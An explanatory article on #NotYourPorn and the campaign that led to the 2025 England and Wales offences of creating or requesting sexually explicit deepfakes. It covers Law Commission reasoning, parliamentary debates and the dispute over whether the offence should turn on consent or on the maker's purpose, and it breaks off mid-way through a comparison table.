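# NotYourPorn and the campaign for a UK offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes

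## The campaign, and what the law covered before 2024

#NotYourPorn is a British campaign group that works against the making and sharing of intimate images without consent. In 2024 it joined with other campaigners to ask for a single law covering all such abuse. Their demands, as the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *New campaign survivors demand law to stop image based abuse* (2024) listed them, were stronger criminal offences, better civil remedies against perpetrators and technology companies, lessons in schools, money for specialist support services, and a commission to hold the companies to account. Parliament enacted something narrower. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 brought in a creation offence, which a person commits by making a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent, whether or not anyone else ever sees it. It also brought in a requesting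 offence for those who ask someone else to make one; campaigners call this solicitation. Both took effect on 6 February 2026, a date the End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law* (2026) greeted as overdue and as only part of what the campaign wanted.

A sexually explicit deepfake is a realistic but fabricated image or video that appears to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. The common method, according to Durham University, is to superimpose someone's likeness on existing pornography. Other makers run an ordinary clothed photograph through a "nudification" app, which replaces the clothes with a generated naked body. Either way, the target need never have posed for an intimate picture. An often repeated figure is that 96% of all deepfakes are non-consensual pornography, which the BBC's *Deepfaked* attributed in 2022 to the cybersecurity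 company Deeptrace. Campaigners were still using it in 2026, but because it dates from 2022 or earlier, it is better evidence of what the technology was first used for than of its present use.

Image-based sexual abuse is a broad category that covers taking, creating or sharing intimate images of someone without consent, or threatening to share them. Campaigners prefer the term to "revenge porn" because, as Byline Times (2025) put it, the victim has done nothing to provoke revenge and the result is abuse, not pornography. The choice of words had legal consequences, because a law written with a vengeful ex-partner in mind will require an intention to hurt, and many people who make or share these images have some other motive.

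To become an Act, a bill must pass through a second reading on its principle, committee and report stages for amendments, and a third reading in both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. The two Houses must also agree on the same text, and the monarch must give Royal Assent. The 2025 offences apply only in England and Wales, one of the United Kingdom's three criminal jurisdictions, although headlines referred to a "UK" offence. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), an August 2026 briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, described Scotland and Northern Ireland as still preparing their own offences.

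### The founding of #NotYourPorn and the Pornhub removal

Kate Isaacs started #NotYourPorn in 2019. According to Global Player's *#NotYourPorn*, a hacker had broken into her best friend's iCloud account, and the friend's intimate videos had then appeared on an adult website. Isaacs wanted tighter regulation of the pornography industry. The group's best-known target was Pornhub, the industry's largest site. #NotYourPorn pressed it to remove unverified content, meaning videos from people whose identity the site had never checked.

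Other groups were making similar complaints. In March 2020 the Taipei Times (2020) reported that a petition from Exodus Cry, an American organisation, had passed 350,000 signatures and had the backing of activists in Britain. Laila Mickelwait, who ran the campaign, argued that Pornhub had no reliable way to establish the age or consent of the people in the videos users posted, about six million a year. Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, denied this and said it had thorough procedures for removing illegal material.

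In December 2020 Pornhub took down all videos from unverified uploaders. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that there were more than 10 million of them and that Pornhub had suspended them pending review.

Accounts sympathetic to #NotYourPorn give it much of the credit for Pornhub's deletions. Metro's *Deepfake porn wreck lives* (2022) credited it with the removal of 10 million non-consensual and child abuse videos. One Young World's *Elena Michael*, a profile of the group's director, traces the deletion of 80% of Pornhub's content to an investigation by #NotYourPorn and the Sunday Times. Metro's version is wrong on at least one point. Pornhub sorted the videos by uploader, not content, so nobody knows how many of the 10 million were abusive.

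The order of events also points to a different immediate cause. On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published Kristof's column *The Children of Pornhub* (2020), which described the site as "infested with rape videos". Pornhub called the allegations irresponsible and untrue, as the BBC reported in *Pornhub bans user uploads after abuse allegations*, but within days it had barred unverified users from uploading. On 10 December Visa and Mastercard stopped their cards from working on the site. The mass removal followed the next Monday, and the Evening Express' *Millions of videos removed as Mastercard and Visa stop people using cards* (2020) traced the card companies' decision to an investigation that Kristof's column had set off. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group, also says it lobbied the card companies. It told Fortune (2020) that it had met both firms earlier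 that year to ask them to stop processing Pornhub's payments. Mickelwait turned her Traffickinghub campaign's own account of the victory into a book, which The Independent's *An activist tried to take down trafficking on Pornhub* discusses.

The BBC wrote that Isaacs's activism "contributed to" the removal, which seems about right. #NotYourPorn had been raising the problem for a year or more before the column appeared, and that work may well have made the column's accusations easier to believe. But Pornhub visibly gave way to pressure from the press and the payment companies, and #NotYourPorn was one of several groups that had been campaigning.

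### The deepfake of Kate Isaacs

The Pornhub campaign made Isaacs a target. One evening she found a video on Twitter that appeared to show her having sex. Someone had used footage from her television interviews about the campaign to put her face on a pornographic performer's body. Whoever posted it tagged her and wrote that the "anti-porn crusader" was only afraid of a tape of her own coming out. Commenters threatened to follow her home, rape her, film it and post the film. Others published her home and work addresses. A colleague reported the posts to Twitter, which removed them, and Isaacs stepped back from campaigning for a time.

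The date of the attack is uncertain. Metro dated it to 2020, but the same article placed the Pornhub success two years before the attack, and the two dates cannot both be right. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the timing as unclear in its entry *Incident 904* and dates the first press reports to October 2022.

Isaacs had expected some kind of reprisal, so before her first television appearance she deleted any picture on her phone that an opponent could use. This did not protect her, because the maker of the deepfake needed only her face, which was on television. She argued in Metro that the usual advice to women about intimate pictures is irrelevant when "anyone can make one of these images or videos".

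Isaacs was then asking for broad legal changes, and an offence of creating deepfakes was not her main demand. She told the BBC that companies should build face-swapping apps that detect sexual content, and that those which had not spent the money to do so were culpable. She told Metro that the apps and the pornography sites needed regulating, and that a legal review taking five years would be out of date by the time it finished. In late November 2022 the government had announced that it would criminalise the sharing of deepfake pornography through the Online Safety Bill, a large and much-delayed bill to regulate the internet. Dawson (2022), in *Will the Online Safety Bill really stop deepfake porn?*, noted that the announcement did not mention creating or possessing such material. Isaacs called the news a huge win but told Dawson that image-based sexual abuse needed separate laws, with a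 dedicated team to review and update them almost every year.

Isaacs came closest to describing what the later offences cover when she discussed another woman's case. A BBC documentary had featured Dina, who discovered that a married colleague and friend had commissioned sexually explicit deepfakes of her. Isaacs said that he had wanted to fantasise about Dina in the most realistic way available, without her consent, and that this was "perfectly legal" because there was no real law against it.

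### The coalition

The joint campaign began in June 2024. McGlynn (2024), in *New Campaign calling for Image Based Abuse Law*, named three organisations as its leaders, with herself as a partner:

- the End Violence Against Women Coalition, an alliance of women's organisations;
- #NotYourPorn;
- Glamour, the women's magazine, whose British edition had held a round table in Parliament earlier in the year at which survivors gave evidence.

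Clare McGlynn is a law professor at Durham University who specialises in image-based sexual abuse. In September the partners relaunched the campaign with a survivor who uses the name Jodie as its leader. She had found sexually explicit deepfakes of herself online in 2021. Her petition, *Deepfake sexual abuse is not ‘porn’. Demand action to stop image-based abuse!*, gathered more than 73,000 signatures.

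Jodie gave the campaign its central case, and the organisations publicised it and lobbied. McGlynn did most of the legal drafting, and has described helping Baroness Owen, the Conservative peer who took the cause through the House of Lords, to write the proposed amendments.

By this stage Isaacs was no longer the group's public voice. The coalition's statements of September 2024 and February 2026 both quote Elena Michael, co-founder and director of #NotYourPorn, and neither mentions Isaacs. Byline Times also spoke to Michael when it covered the subject in April 2025. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, includes thanks to an "Elena", who is very probably Michael. *Image-Based Abuse Petition Delivered to 10 Downing Street* (McGlynn, 2026) names Imam Mazhari as the group's representative when the campaigners delivered their petition on 6 February 2026. The Pornhub campaign and the public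 testimony of 2022 were Isaacs's work, but on this evidence Michael and her colleagues were responsible for the group's part in the 2025 Act.

### The sharing offences of 2015 and 2023

Section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* first made it a specific offence in England and Wales to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of a person who appears in it, and with the intention of causing that person distress. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. Parliament later widened the section to cover threats to disclose, after a campaign by the domestic abuse charity Refuge.

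The words about distress are an intent requirement, meaning that prosecutors must prove a further purpose as well as the deliberate act. According to the official notes to the Act, a defendant does not have the intention to cause distress merely because distress naturally followed from the disclosure. A man who shared his former girlfriend's pictures to impress his friends, or sold them, might therefore cause her great distress without committing the offence. Dawson links this focus on intent to a lack of prosecutions.

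Victims of deepfakes appear to have faced a more basic obstacle, which was that section 33 did not cover deepfakes at all, whatever the sharer intended. *Government crackdown on image-based abuse* (2023), the Ministry of Justice's announcement of its reforms in June 2023, said that sharing deepfakes would become criminal "for the first time". The BBC's 2022 report on Isaacs had instead presented the need to prove intended distress as the loophole that let makers of such videos escape the law.

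The government proposed those reforms as amendments to the Online Safety Bill, to be debated at report stage in the Lords. The bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023, and the new offences came into force on 31 January 2024, the same day section 33 was repealed. The government credited the change to Georgia Harrison, a television personality whose former partner had shared a film of her, to the MP Dame Maria Miller, and to the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales. It did not mention #NotYourPorn, though One Young World lists Harrison among more than 450 survivors the group has supported and says the group helped to shape the Act.

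Section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* put four offences into the older Sexual Offences Act 2003. The base sharing offence has these elements:

1. A person intentionally shares a photograph or film.
2. It "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state.
3. That other person does not consent to the sharing.
4. The sharer does not reasonably believe that they consent.

The phrase "appears to show" extends the offence to deepfakes, as the College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state* explains to officers. Nothing in the list concerns motive, so the offence is consent-based. It requires that the person shown did not consent and that the person sharing the image did not reasonably believe they had. The government said the maximum penalty was six months in prison.

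Two more serious versions of the offence also require proof of motive, and each carries a maximum sentence of two years. One applies where the sharer meant to cause distress, alarm or humiliation, the other where the purpose was sexual gratification. The fourth offence is threatening to share an intimate image. Prosecutors must show that the person making the threat either intended the victim to fear that they would carry it out or was reckless about that fear. Antoniou (2023), in *Online Safety Bill*, calls the approach tiered. A prosecutor who could not prove the purpose lost the case under section 33, but could still secure a conviction for the base offence under the new scheme, where proof of purpose made the crime more serious.

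All four offences require someone to share an image or threaten to share it. A man who makes a sexually explicit deepfake of a colleague, knowing that the colleague has not consented, commits none of them if he keeps the image on his own computer and does not threaten to share it.

A deepfake maker in south-east England, whom the BBC called Gorkem, began with videos of celebrities for his own gratification. He moved on to women he was attracted to, including colleagues he barely knew. He described walking into work afterwards and acting as if nothing had happened. He thought the women could simply say that the videos were fake and get on with their day. Later he took paid commissions. If he had still been making deepfakes in February 2024, he could have been prosecuted under the new base offence for sending a finished video to a customer, but not for making videos of his colleagues that he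 kept to himself. None of the four offences dealt specifically with customers who ordered deepfakes, as Dina's colleague had done. The Law Commission, whose 2022 report was the basis for the new scheme, had not recommended a creation offence.

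## Making an image without sharing it: the 2024 proposal

In 2019 the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission to review the law on making, taking and sharing intimate images. The Commission received 354 written responses and reported in July 2022. Some respondents said that making these images might be common and could do the same kinds of harm as other image-based sexual abuse. *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the Commission's summary of its report, said in response that most of the harm arises when someone shares the image or threatens to. The Commission wanted sharing and threatening to share to be crimes, but saw no need to criminalise making as well.

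### The Law Commission's objections

*Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) explains that, in its full report, the Commission accepted that making a sexually explicit deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy. But the Commission thought that a person who does not know about the image suffers little or no harm, and that punishing the maker would therefore interfere too much with freedom of expression. It also wrote that a making offence "would be difficult to enforce" and that a sharing offence could deal with the worst consequences (quoted by the solicitor Reece-Greenhalgh in *Deepfakes and the criminal law*).

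The Commission also worried about criminalising too many people, although in its summary it raised this about possessing intimate images, not making them. People forget where they have stored old pictures, and the police could not follow up every report. That argument does not apply well to making deepfakes, which people do deliberately. A better argument for restraint is that many makers may need education more than punishment. Reece-Greenhalgh expects many of them to be adolescent boys experimenting with software.

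The Commission's position was hardest to defend where it treated taking an image differently from making one. It recommended that taking an intimate image without consent should be an offence whatever the motive. A man who hid a camera in a bathroom and never showed anyone the film would be guilty even if the woman never found out. According to Allen, the Commission thought taking was different because it violates privacy in a more tangible way. This reasoning has some merit, because the camera records the woman's real body, while a deepfake maker learns nothing true about it. But if secret filming can be a crime even when the victim never finds out, a victim's ignorance is not enough to excuse a deepfake maker.

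Allen also accuses the Commission of inconsistency, but this argument is less convincing. The Commission had said that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in intimate image cases, and Allen infers that the wrong must lie in the act itself. But the Commission's reasons were practical, since proof of harm would be hard to obtain, distressing for victims and an obstacle to conviction. Similarly, Parliament banned speeding because of the harm it causes, but prosecutors do not have to prove that a speeding driver hurt anyone.

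### The case for punishing creation alone

In July 2024, Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, a researcher at the University of Lucerne, published *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, a detailed case for a creation offence. They argue that creating these images violates sexual autonomy, leaves women under a constant threat of release, and silences them. The hardest case for these arguments is an image that its subject never discovers.

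On autonomy, McGlynn and Toparlak argue that the maker decides how a woman appears, talks and acts in a sexual scene, when the decision should be hers. This applies even if she never finds out. They compare deepfakes to voyeurism, which most countries punish whether or not the victim knew that anyone was watching. They add that the images feel real to the women in them, and quote a victim for whom the original photograph had come to feel like "the picture of an assault". Only someone who has discovered the deepfake can feel that, so it does not justify criminalising images that the woman never discovers. For those images, the argument rests on the claim that nobody should use a real person's likeness in this way without asking. That is a serious ground for an offence, and the Commission had conceded most of it. But taken alone it would also cover a skilful pencil drawing, which McGlynn and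 Toparlak regard as a different matter.

They treat deepfakes differently from drawings because a deepfake is a digital file, which the maker can send to anyone in seconds and a hacker can steal. "The image is the threat," they write. A woman who doesn't know about the file cannot feel threatened by it, but she is still at risk, as people are from a gas leak they cannot smell. The sharing offences do not remove this risk, because they apply only to people who share intentionally. If a hacker steals a deepfake from the maker's laptop and publishes it, the maker has not shared it. This is probably their best argument about images the woman has not discovered, though its strength depends on how often private files get out, which is hard to know.

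The argument about speech fares worse on this test. McGlynn and Toparlak say that fear of deepfakes drives women out of public life or makes them restrict what they do online. Knowing that anyone with a photograph can make a deepfake may have that effect, but a single image cannot if its subject never discovers it. The argument is therefore about the practice as a whole, and it supports a creation offence only if the offence would reduce the practice or reassure women. The evidence on deterrence is thin. McGlynn and Toparlak cite a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group, in which most respondents who admitted to image-based sexual abuse thought criminal penalties would have been the most effective deterrent. But people are poor judges of what would have stopped them, and the survey came before nudification apps were in wide use. Allen cites Jonathon Penney's research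 on women who censor themselves online, but it concerns responses to online abuse and to the sharing of intimate images.

In reply to the worry about over-criminalisation, McGlynn and Toparlak point out that the police get involved only once someone learns of the image. Reece-Greenhalgh expects such cases to arise when officers search a device for some other reason, or when another person gets into it. McGlynn and Toparlak cite a British case in which a man convicted of plotting to rape and murder a television celebrity turned out to have sexually explicit deepfakes of her. So a creation offence would in practice apply to images that the maker kept private and someone else found. By then the person depicted may well know about the image, which makes the Commission's point about the unaware victim much weaker.

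Police who find a deepfake on a suspect's computer must still show that the suspect made it and did not simply receive it, and Reece-Greenhalgh thinks this may take forensic work on several devices. McGlynn and Toparlak reply that many offences are hard to enforce and that Parliament creates them anyway, partly to declare the conduct wrong. This is a fair answer to the objection that an offence with few convictions is pointless, but it does not make convictions more likely.

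### What the prevalence figures count

Speakers in Parliament have said that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those show women. Both figures come from a 2023 count by a company, Home Security Heroes. McGlynn and Toparlak cite the same count for the 99% figure and for a 550% rise in deepfake pornography videos since 2019. The company counted videos available online, so somebody had already shared them. Its figures are therefore evidence about who the targets are and how fast the published material has grown, but they do not directly measure images that makers keep to themselves.

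Figures on the use of the tools come closer to measuring private creation. The Law Commission reported that one website for virtually stripping photographs of women had 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021. McGlynn and Toparlak cite 52 Telegram groups, used to obtain non-consensual intimate images, that together had at least a million users in September 2023. They also say that the nudification app ClothOff had more than half a million subscribers by May 2024. These figures don't count images, and some users will have returned many times or made nothing, but this much use very likely included a great deal of private creation.

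### From refusal to new clause 86

The idea reached Parliament in January 2024 as an opposition amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill, a broad government bill on crime and sentencing. While a Commons committee was examining the bill, the Labour MP Alex Norris proposed an offence of "faking intimate photographs or films using digital technology". The text appears in Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Criminal Justice Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*. The offence would have applied only if the maker acted for sexual gratification, to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to commit one of two existing intimate image offences. The maximum sentence would have been two years in prison. The accused would have had a defence if they could prove consent or a reasonable excuse.

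Jess Phillips, another Labour MP, supported Norris and told the committee that people had alerted her to sexual deepfakes of her on pornographic websites. She had never tried to do anything about them, "because what is the point?" Laura Farris, the justice minister, refused the amendment. She said the government accepted the Law Commission's recommendation "for now" and that the Online Safety Act dealt with sharing. She had also asked officials about a schoolboy who makes a deepfake of another pupil and shows it to nobody, and they told her he would already be breaking the law on indecent images of children. Norris replied that the Commission's report "was not carved on tablets of stone", but withdrew the amendment.

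Three months later the UK government changed its mind. Its press release of 16 April, *Government cracks down on 'deepfakes' creation* (2024), promised an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes, with an unlimited fine. Farris now called making these images "completely unacceptable irrespective of whether the image is shared".

Glamour had been campaigning for the change, and MPs gave the magazine much of the credit. Greg Clark, a Conservative, told the Commons that the campaigners Glamour had brought together deserved credit for bringing the issue to the House, and that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had also recommended an offence. Farris thanked the Glamour team for an "excellent campaign" but said she had been "halfway through trying to make the change myself" when she learned of it. She also told MPs that her clause had the same intent as Norris's amendment.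 The April press release quoted Glamour's European editorial director and Cally Jane Beech, a former Love Island contestant who had campaigned on the subject, but did not mention #NotYourPorn.

The Commons agreed to the offence, as new clause 86, on 15 May without a vote. The UK Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill (Report Stage Decisions)* (2024) prints it in full. A person would have committed the offence by:

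1. intentionally creating a "purported sexual image" of someone else,
2. without that person's consent,
3. either intending to cause them alarm, distress or humiliation, or for the purpose of sexual gratification, the maker's own or another person's.

A purported sexual image was one that looked like a photograph or film of an adult but was wholly or partly fake. It had to show a sexual act, something else sexual that is not ordinarily done in public, or exposed genitals, anus or breasts. This definition was narrower than that of "intimate" images in the sharing offences, and McGlynn and Toparlak noted that a maker might escape liability by covering the nipples with emojis. Retouching a real nude photograph without adding anything sexual would not have counted as "creating" an image. A reasonable belief that the subject consented ruled out a conviction for making an image for sexual gratification,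 but not for making one to humiliate.

The clause would have covered Gorkem, the deepfake maker the BBC interviewed, when he made videos of colleagues for his own gratification. It was less clear whether it covered Dina's colleague, who had asked someone else to make the deepfakes. It did not cover someone who made a deepfake only as a joke. The Conservative MP Dame Maria Miller objected that the government had abandoned the consent-based approach of the Online Safety Act.

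### The fine and the teenage boys

The only penalty for creating an image was a fine. Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Justice Bill Debate* records Farris's defence of this limit. She acknowledged that the government had departed from the Law Commission's advice, but said ministers had responded to its concerns by trying to limit the risk of criminalising young people, "particularly teenage boys". Offenders would not go on the sex offenders register for creation alone, but sharing the image could lead to both prison and registration.

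Her answer in January about the schoolboy shows that this protection was limited. A boy who makes a deepfake of a classmate under 18 comes under the much older law on indecent images of children, so new clause 86 would not have helped him. It could have helped only boys who made images of adults, such as a teacher or a celebrity. To protect them, the government gave every adult offender the same low penalty. McGlynn and Toparlak point out that most jurisdictions already have guidance limiting the use of criminal law against young people, which would have been a more direct solution.

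Farris argued for the offence on the grounds that the images carry an "inherent risk" for the person shown and for society, and that making them is a gateway to more serious offending. She also said that Britain was the first national legislature to take this step, or among the first. "Among the first" is correct, because a Dutch court had applied a law against making sexual images to a deepfake in November 2023, and sentenced a man who had both made and distributed one to 180 hours of community service. The Australian state of Victoria and the American state of Texas also had creation offences.

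### Whether websites and app stores reacted

Farris told MPs that within days of the April announcement two of the major deepfake or nudification sites had blocked British users. McGlynn and Toparlak also write that the largest deepfake pornography website and a nudification app blocked access from the UK after the proposal, and they link to a WIRED report on the website. The timing makes the proposed law a likely cause. Both services remained open to users elsewhere.

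The claim about app stores is weaker. Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, said she had been "told" that Apple and Google had removed a number of apps for making deepfake nudes since the announcement, but she did not say by whom. McGlynn and Toparlak wanted to show that criminal law changes how companies behave, but they mentioned only the website and the nudification app. In the same document, two months after Ford spoke, they described nudification technology as "widely available in app stores", so any removals had been incomplete.

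### The clause falls

Campaigners had welcomed the proposal but did not consider it enough. Beech called it "a huge step", and Glamour called it "an important first step" with a long way still to go. The motive requirement conflicted with what campaigners had said for years. In *Law Commission reforms would strengthen protections for women and girls online* (2022), the End Violence Against Women Coalition had insisted that any such offence should rest on consent and not on the perpetrator's motivation. McGlynn and Toparlak later criticised the clause for the same reason, and because it did not clearly cover people who ask others to make an image.

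Farris had promised Miller further discussion as the bill went through Parliament, but on 22 May, a week after the Commons agreed to the clause, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July. A bill lapses if it has not become law when Parliament is dissolved, and a new government that wants the same measure has to start again. The Criminal Justice Bill still had a second day of report stage to come in the Commons and had not reached the Lords, so new clause 86 lapsed with it. When the joint campaign began in June, no creation offence was in force and no bill before Parliament would have introduced one.

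## Consent or purpose: Baroness Owen's bill and the intent requirement

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won, but the King's Speech, which sets out a new government's planned bills, did not mention a ban. On 6 September Baroness Owen introduced her own bill in the House of Lords. It was a private member's bill, meaning its sponsor was not a minister, and few of those become law without government support.

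The UK Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* would have made it an offence to take a sexually explicit photograph or film of someone, or to create one digitally, if the person shown did not consent and the maker did not reasonably believe that they did. Soliciting either act would also have been an offence. Courts could have sent offenders to prison, whereas new clause 86 had allowed only a fine. They could also have ordered offenders to delete every copy they controlled, on paper or in the cloud. The accused would have had a defence if they proved a reasonable excuse. The law was to take effect on the day it passed.

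The solicitation clause came from Jodie's experience. Someone she considered her best friend had taken clothed pictures from her private Instagram page and posted them on forums, asking others to turn them into pornography. The bill also widened the legal definition of an "intimate state" to include anything a reasonable person would consider sexual by its nature. Owen wanted this to cover pictures of clothed women to which men had added semen, either physically or with AI.

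Owen thanked Clare McGlynn for her "thoughtful and unwavering counsel" and named #NotYourPorn among six organisations and campaigns backing the bill. Durham University's *Changing the law on explicit deepfakes* (2025) credits McGlynn and Owen jointly with drafting the proposal that the government later adopted. #NotYourPorn's clearest contribution to the text, in January 2025, concerned time limits. Prosecutors normally have six months from a minor offence to begin a case in a magistrates' court, but a woman might not discover a deepfake until much later. Owen told the Lords that campaigners at #NotYourPorn had alerted her to this problem. By then she had already proposed that the six months should run from the day the victim found out.

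### The second reading

The Lords debated the bill on 13 December 2024. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Plaid Cymru peers supported it, as did several independents and a bishop. Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* (2024) records 23 speakers in favour, including Owen. Revenge Porn Helpline's *If Not Now, When?* (2024) gives 24, which seems to include the justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, who declined to support the bill.

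Ponsonby said he found it "difficult to disagree" with anything he had heard, but that the government would bring forward its own legislation in the same session of Parliament. He wanted the new offence to fit existing law and to work in court. Earlier in the debate, several peers had argued that ministers could fix any drafting problems by amending Owen's bill. Baroness Penn, a former Conservative minister, suspected that the reluctance to do so was a matter of habit. Her own briefings on private members' bills had sometimes praised a bill and then listed reasons to refuse it, and when she asked about solving the problems instead, she was told that this was not how things were done.

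Owen asked Ponsonby to promise that any offence the government introduced would be based on consent, with no need to prove intent. He said only that ministers were "actively considering" the point.

### Deliberate creation, further purpose and strict liability

The intent requirement that campaigners opposed concerns only a person's purpose in creating an image, such as arousing himself or humiliating the woman depicted. Someone who runs a colleague's photograph through a nudification app intends to create the image, whatever his purpose. Peers often said that a consent-based offence would have no intent element, but prosecutors would still have to prove that he created the image deliberately.

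Strict liability goes further, as prosecutors need not prove a guilty state of mind about at least one part of the offence. For example, a driver who breaks the speed limit is guilty even if he reasonably believed he was under it. Baroness Foster told the House that under Owen's bill "there is strict liability", and Lord Clement-Jones agreed, adding that "mens rea" (a guilty mind) did not come into it.

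This was imprecise, because strict liability on consent would have convicted a man who reasonably but wrongly believed that a woman had consented, and under Owen's bill he would not have been guilty. The bill was less clear about whether creation had to be deliberate. The offence of taking an image, whose definition included digital creation, required the accused to act "intentionally", but the separate creation offence left the word out. A court would probably have read it in, because English judges presume that Parliament wants proof of a guilty mind unless it indicates otherwise. Owen's January amendment used "intentionally" throughout. Lord Pannick, a barrister, accurately described the position that month as "no intent element other than intent to create the image".

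The label probably did not help the bill's supporters. It made it sound as though blameless people could be convicted, which was close to what ministers said they feared.

### The case against an intent requirement

The argument began from the claim that the wrong lies in the lack of consent, which McGlynn calls "the core wrong" in a November 2024 briefing for the bill. On that view, making the image is wrong in itself, and it makes no difference whether a man who makes a pornographic video of a colleague wants to enjoy it, hurt her or amuse his friends. Motive can still affect how serious the offence is. Lord Browne, a Labour peer, suggested treating an intention to harm as a reason for a higher sentence, which is roughly how the sharing offences work.

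Supporters of the bill also argued that purpose is too hard to prove. Baroness Kidron called intent "unenforceable", and Pannick expected defendants to offer "all sorts of spurious explanations". Cyberflashing, or sending someone an unsolicited picture of genitals, is a good test of this claim. It became an offence on 31 January 2024. Kingsley Napley's *First cyber-flashing conviction under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2024) explains that prosecutors must prove a further intention.

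Prosecutors have managed to prove purpose in cyberflashing cases. Mancunian Matters' *Fewer than 50 convictions for cyberflashing in a year* (2025) reports 57 prosecutions and 43 convictions in 2024, a conviction rate of about 75%. The first man convicted, Nicholas Hawkes, pleaded guilty to sending pictures to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. He received 52 weeks in prison, plus 14 weeks for breaching an earlier court order, according to South China Morning Post's *First cyberflasher convicted under England's new law sentenced*. In a later case, described in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Musician sentenced cyberflashing*, prosecutors charged a man within hours of receiving the police file.

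Intent is easier to prove in these cases than it would be in many deepfake cases, though. A cyberflasher sends the picture to his victim, and sending it is strong evidence of his motive, but a man who keeps a deepfake on his laptop has sent nothing. Magistrates might still readily infer a sexual purpose from a pornographic video that he made and kept. An intent to humiliate would be harder to prove if he never meant the woman to find out.

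McGlynn's argument is more careful than Kidron's. She says that police officers who know they must prove a motive are less likely to investigate, so many cases never reach a prosecutor. Court figures cannot test this because they count only the cases that reach court. End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Latest data shows image-based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025) reports that police recorded about 13,000 offences of cyberflashing and of sharing or threatening to share intimate images in the year to March 2025. It would be useful to compare the charging rate for cyberflashing with the rate for the base sharing offence, which needs no proof of motive. The Office for National Statistics' *FOI reference* (2025), a response to a request for charges and convictions for these offences, supplied none and referred the requester to the Crown Prosecution Service.

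If cyberflashing does have a lower charging rate, the intent requirement might not be the reason. Jessica Ringrose, a professor whose research informed the cyberflashing law, told Mancunian Matters that many police officers she had spoken to had "no idea" about the new online offences. She also said that rape rarely leads to prosecution. The offence of rape is based on consent, so removing the intent requirement would not by itself make cases easy to prosecute. It would remove one obstacle, but the available figures do not show how large.

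The remaining argument was about consistency. The base sharing offence already required no proof of purpose, and it would be odd for police to need that proof against someone who made an image but not against someone who passed it on. Dame Maria Miller had objected to new clause 86 on this ground in May 2024. Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Maria Miller contributions to the Criminal Justice Bill 2023-24* records her calling it an "almost backward step" because it had no base offence resting on consent alone. Farris, then the justice minister, replied that the clause did require a lack of consent. This was true, but Miller's complaint was that it also required proof of purpose. Farris then said that the measure was new for any government and asked for "an iterative approach for the time being". That was a reason to legislate cautiously, but it did not explain why the offence should depend on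 purpose.

Farris was also worried about criminalising teenage boys, but an intent requirement protects them poorly. A boy who makes a deepfake of a teacher because it arouses him has the purpose that the clause punished, while one who does it for a laugh would be spared. McGlynn preferred to leave such cases to prosecutors, and quoted the Law Commission, which had relied on their discretion to deal with "very borderline criminal culpability" when it recommended a base sharing offence without a motive test.

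Campaigners repeatedly said that victims would have to prove the maker's motives. In reply to Owen, Ponsonby pointed out that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service would have to do so. He was right about the law, but he did not address how difficult purpose is to prove. In practice, a victim may have to supply much of the evidence, especially if the suspect is a former partner.

In the earlier debates on cyberflashing, a Conservative minister, Lord Parkinson, had argued that a consent-based offence might expose a victim's sexual history in court. McGlynn replied that the same objection would apply to the sharing offence. It was weaker still against deepfakes, since the government's own wording also made prosecutors prove that the woman had not consented. (By December 2024 Parkinson was supporting Owen's bill.)

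### Four cases under the January amendment

On 7 January 2025 the government announced that it would put a creation offence in its forthcoming Crime and Policing Bill. The same ministerial statement, Davies-Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse and Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, also promised a base offence of taking a real intimate photograph without consent, without requiring proof of purpose. Ministers had therefore accepted an offence based purely on consent for real photographs, even if nobody else ever saw them.

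They did not extend this to deepfakes. By then, Owen had proposed her offence as an amendment to another government bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was going through the Lords. On 22 January the government put forward its own amendment to that bill. The text in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* repeated new clause 86 almost unchanged, including the two purposes and the fine as the only penalty. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, defended it in a letter to the chair of the Commons Women and Equalities Committee. Sackman (2025), in *Government Amendment at Report Stage*, said it covered "the culpable creation of sexually explicit deepfakes" and that ministers had designed it with the Crown Prosecution Service.

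Owen's rival amendment kept the consent-based wording of her bill. The table compares the two amendments in cases where the maker acted deliberately and the woman did not in fact consent.

| The maker | Government amendment | Owen's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| An ex-partner who wants to humiliate her | Guilty, if prosecutors prove that he meant to cause her alarm, distress or humiliation | Guilty, whatever his purpose |
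| A stranger who wants to arouse himself | Guilty, if prosecutors prove a sexual purpose | Guilty, whatever his purpose |
| A man who says it was a joke | Guilty only if prosecutors prove one of those two purposes | Guilty, unless he proves a reasonable excuse |
| A man who wrongly believed that she consented | Not guilty if his purpose was sexual and his belief was reasonable; guilty if he meant to humiliate her, even if his belief was reasonable | Not guilty if his belief was reasonable |

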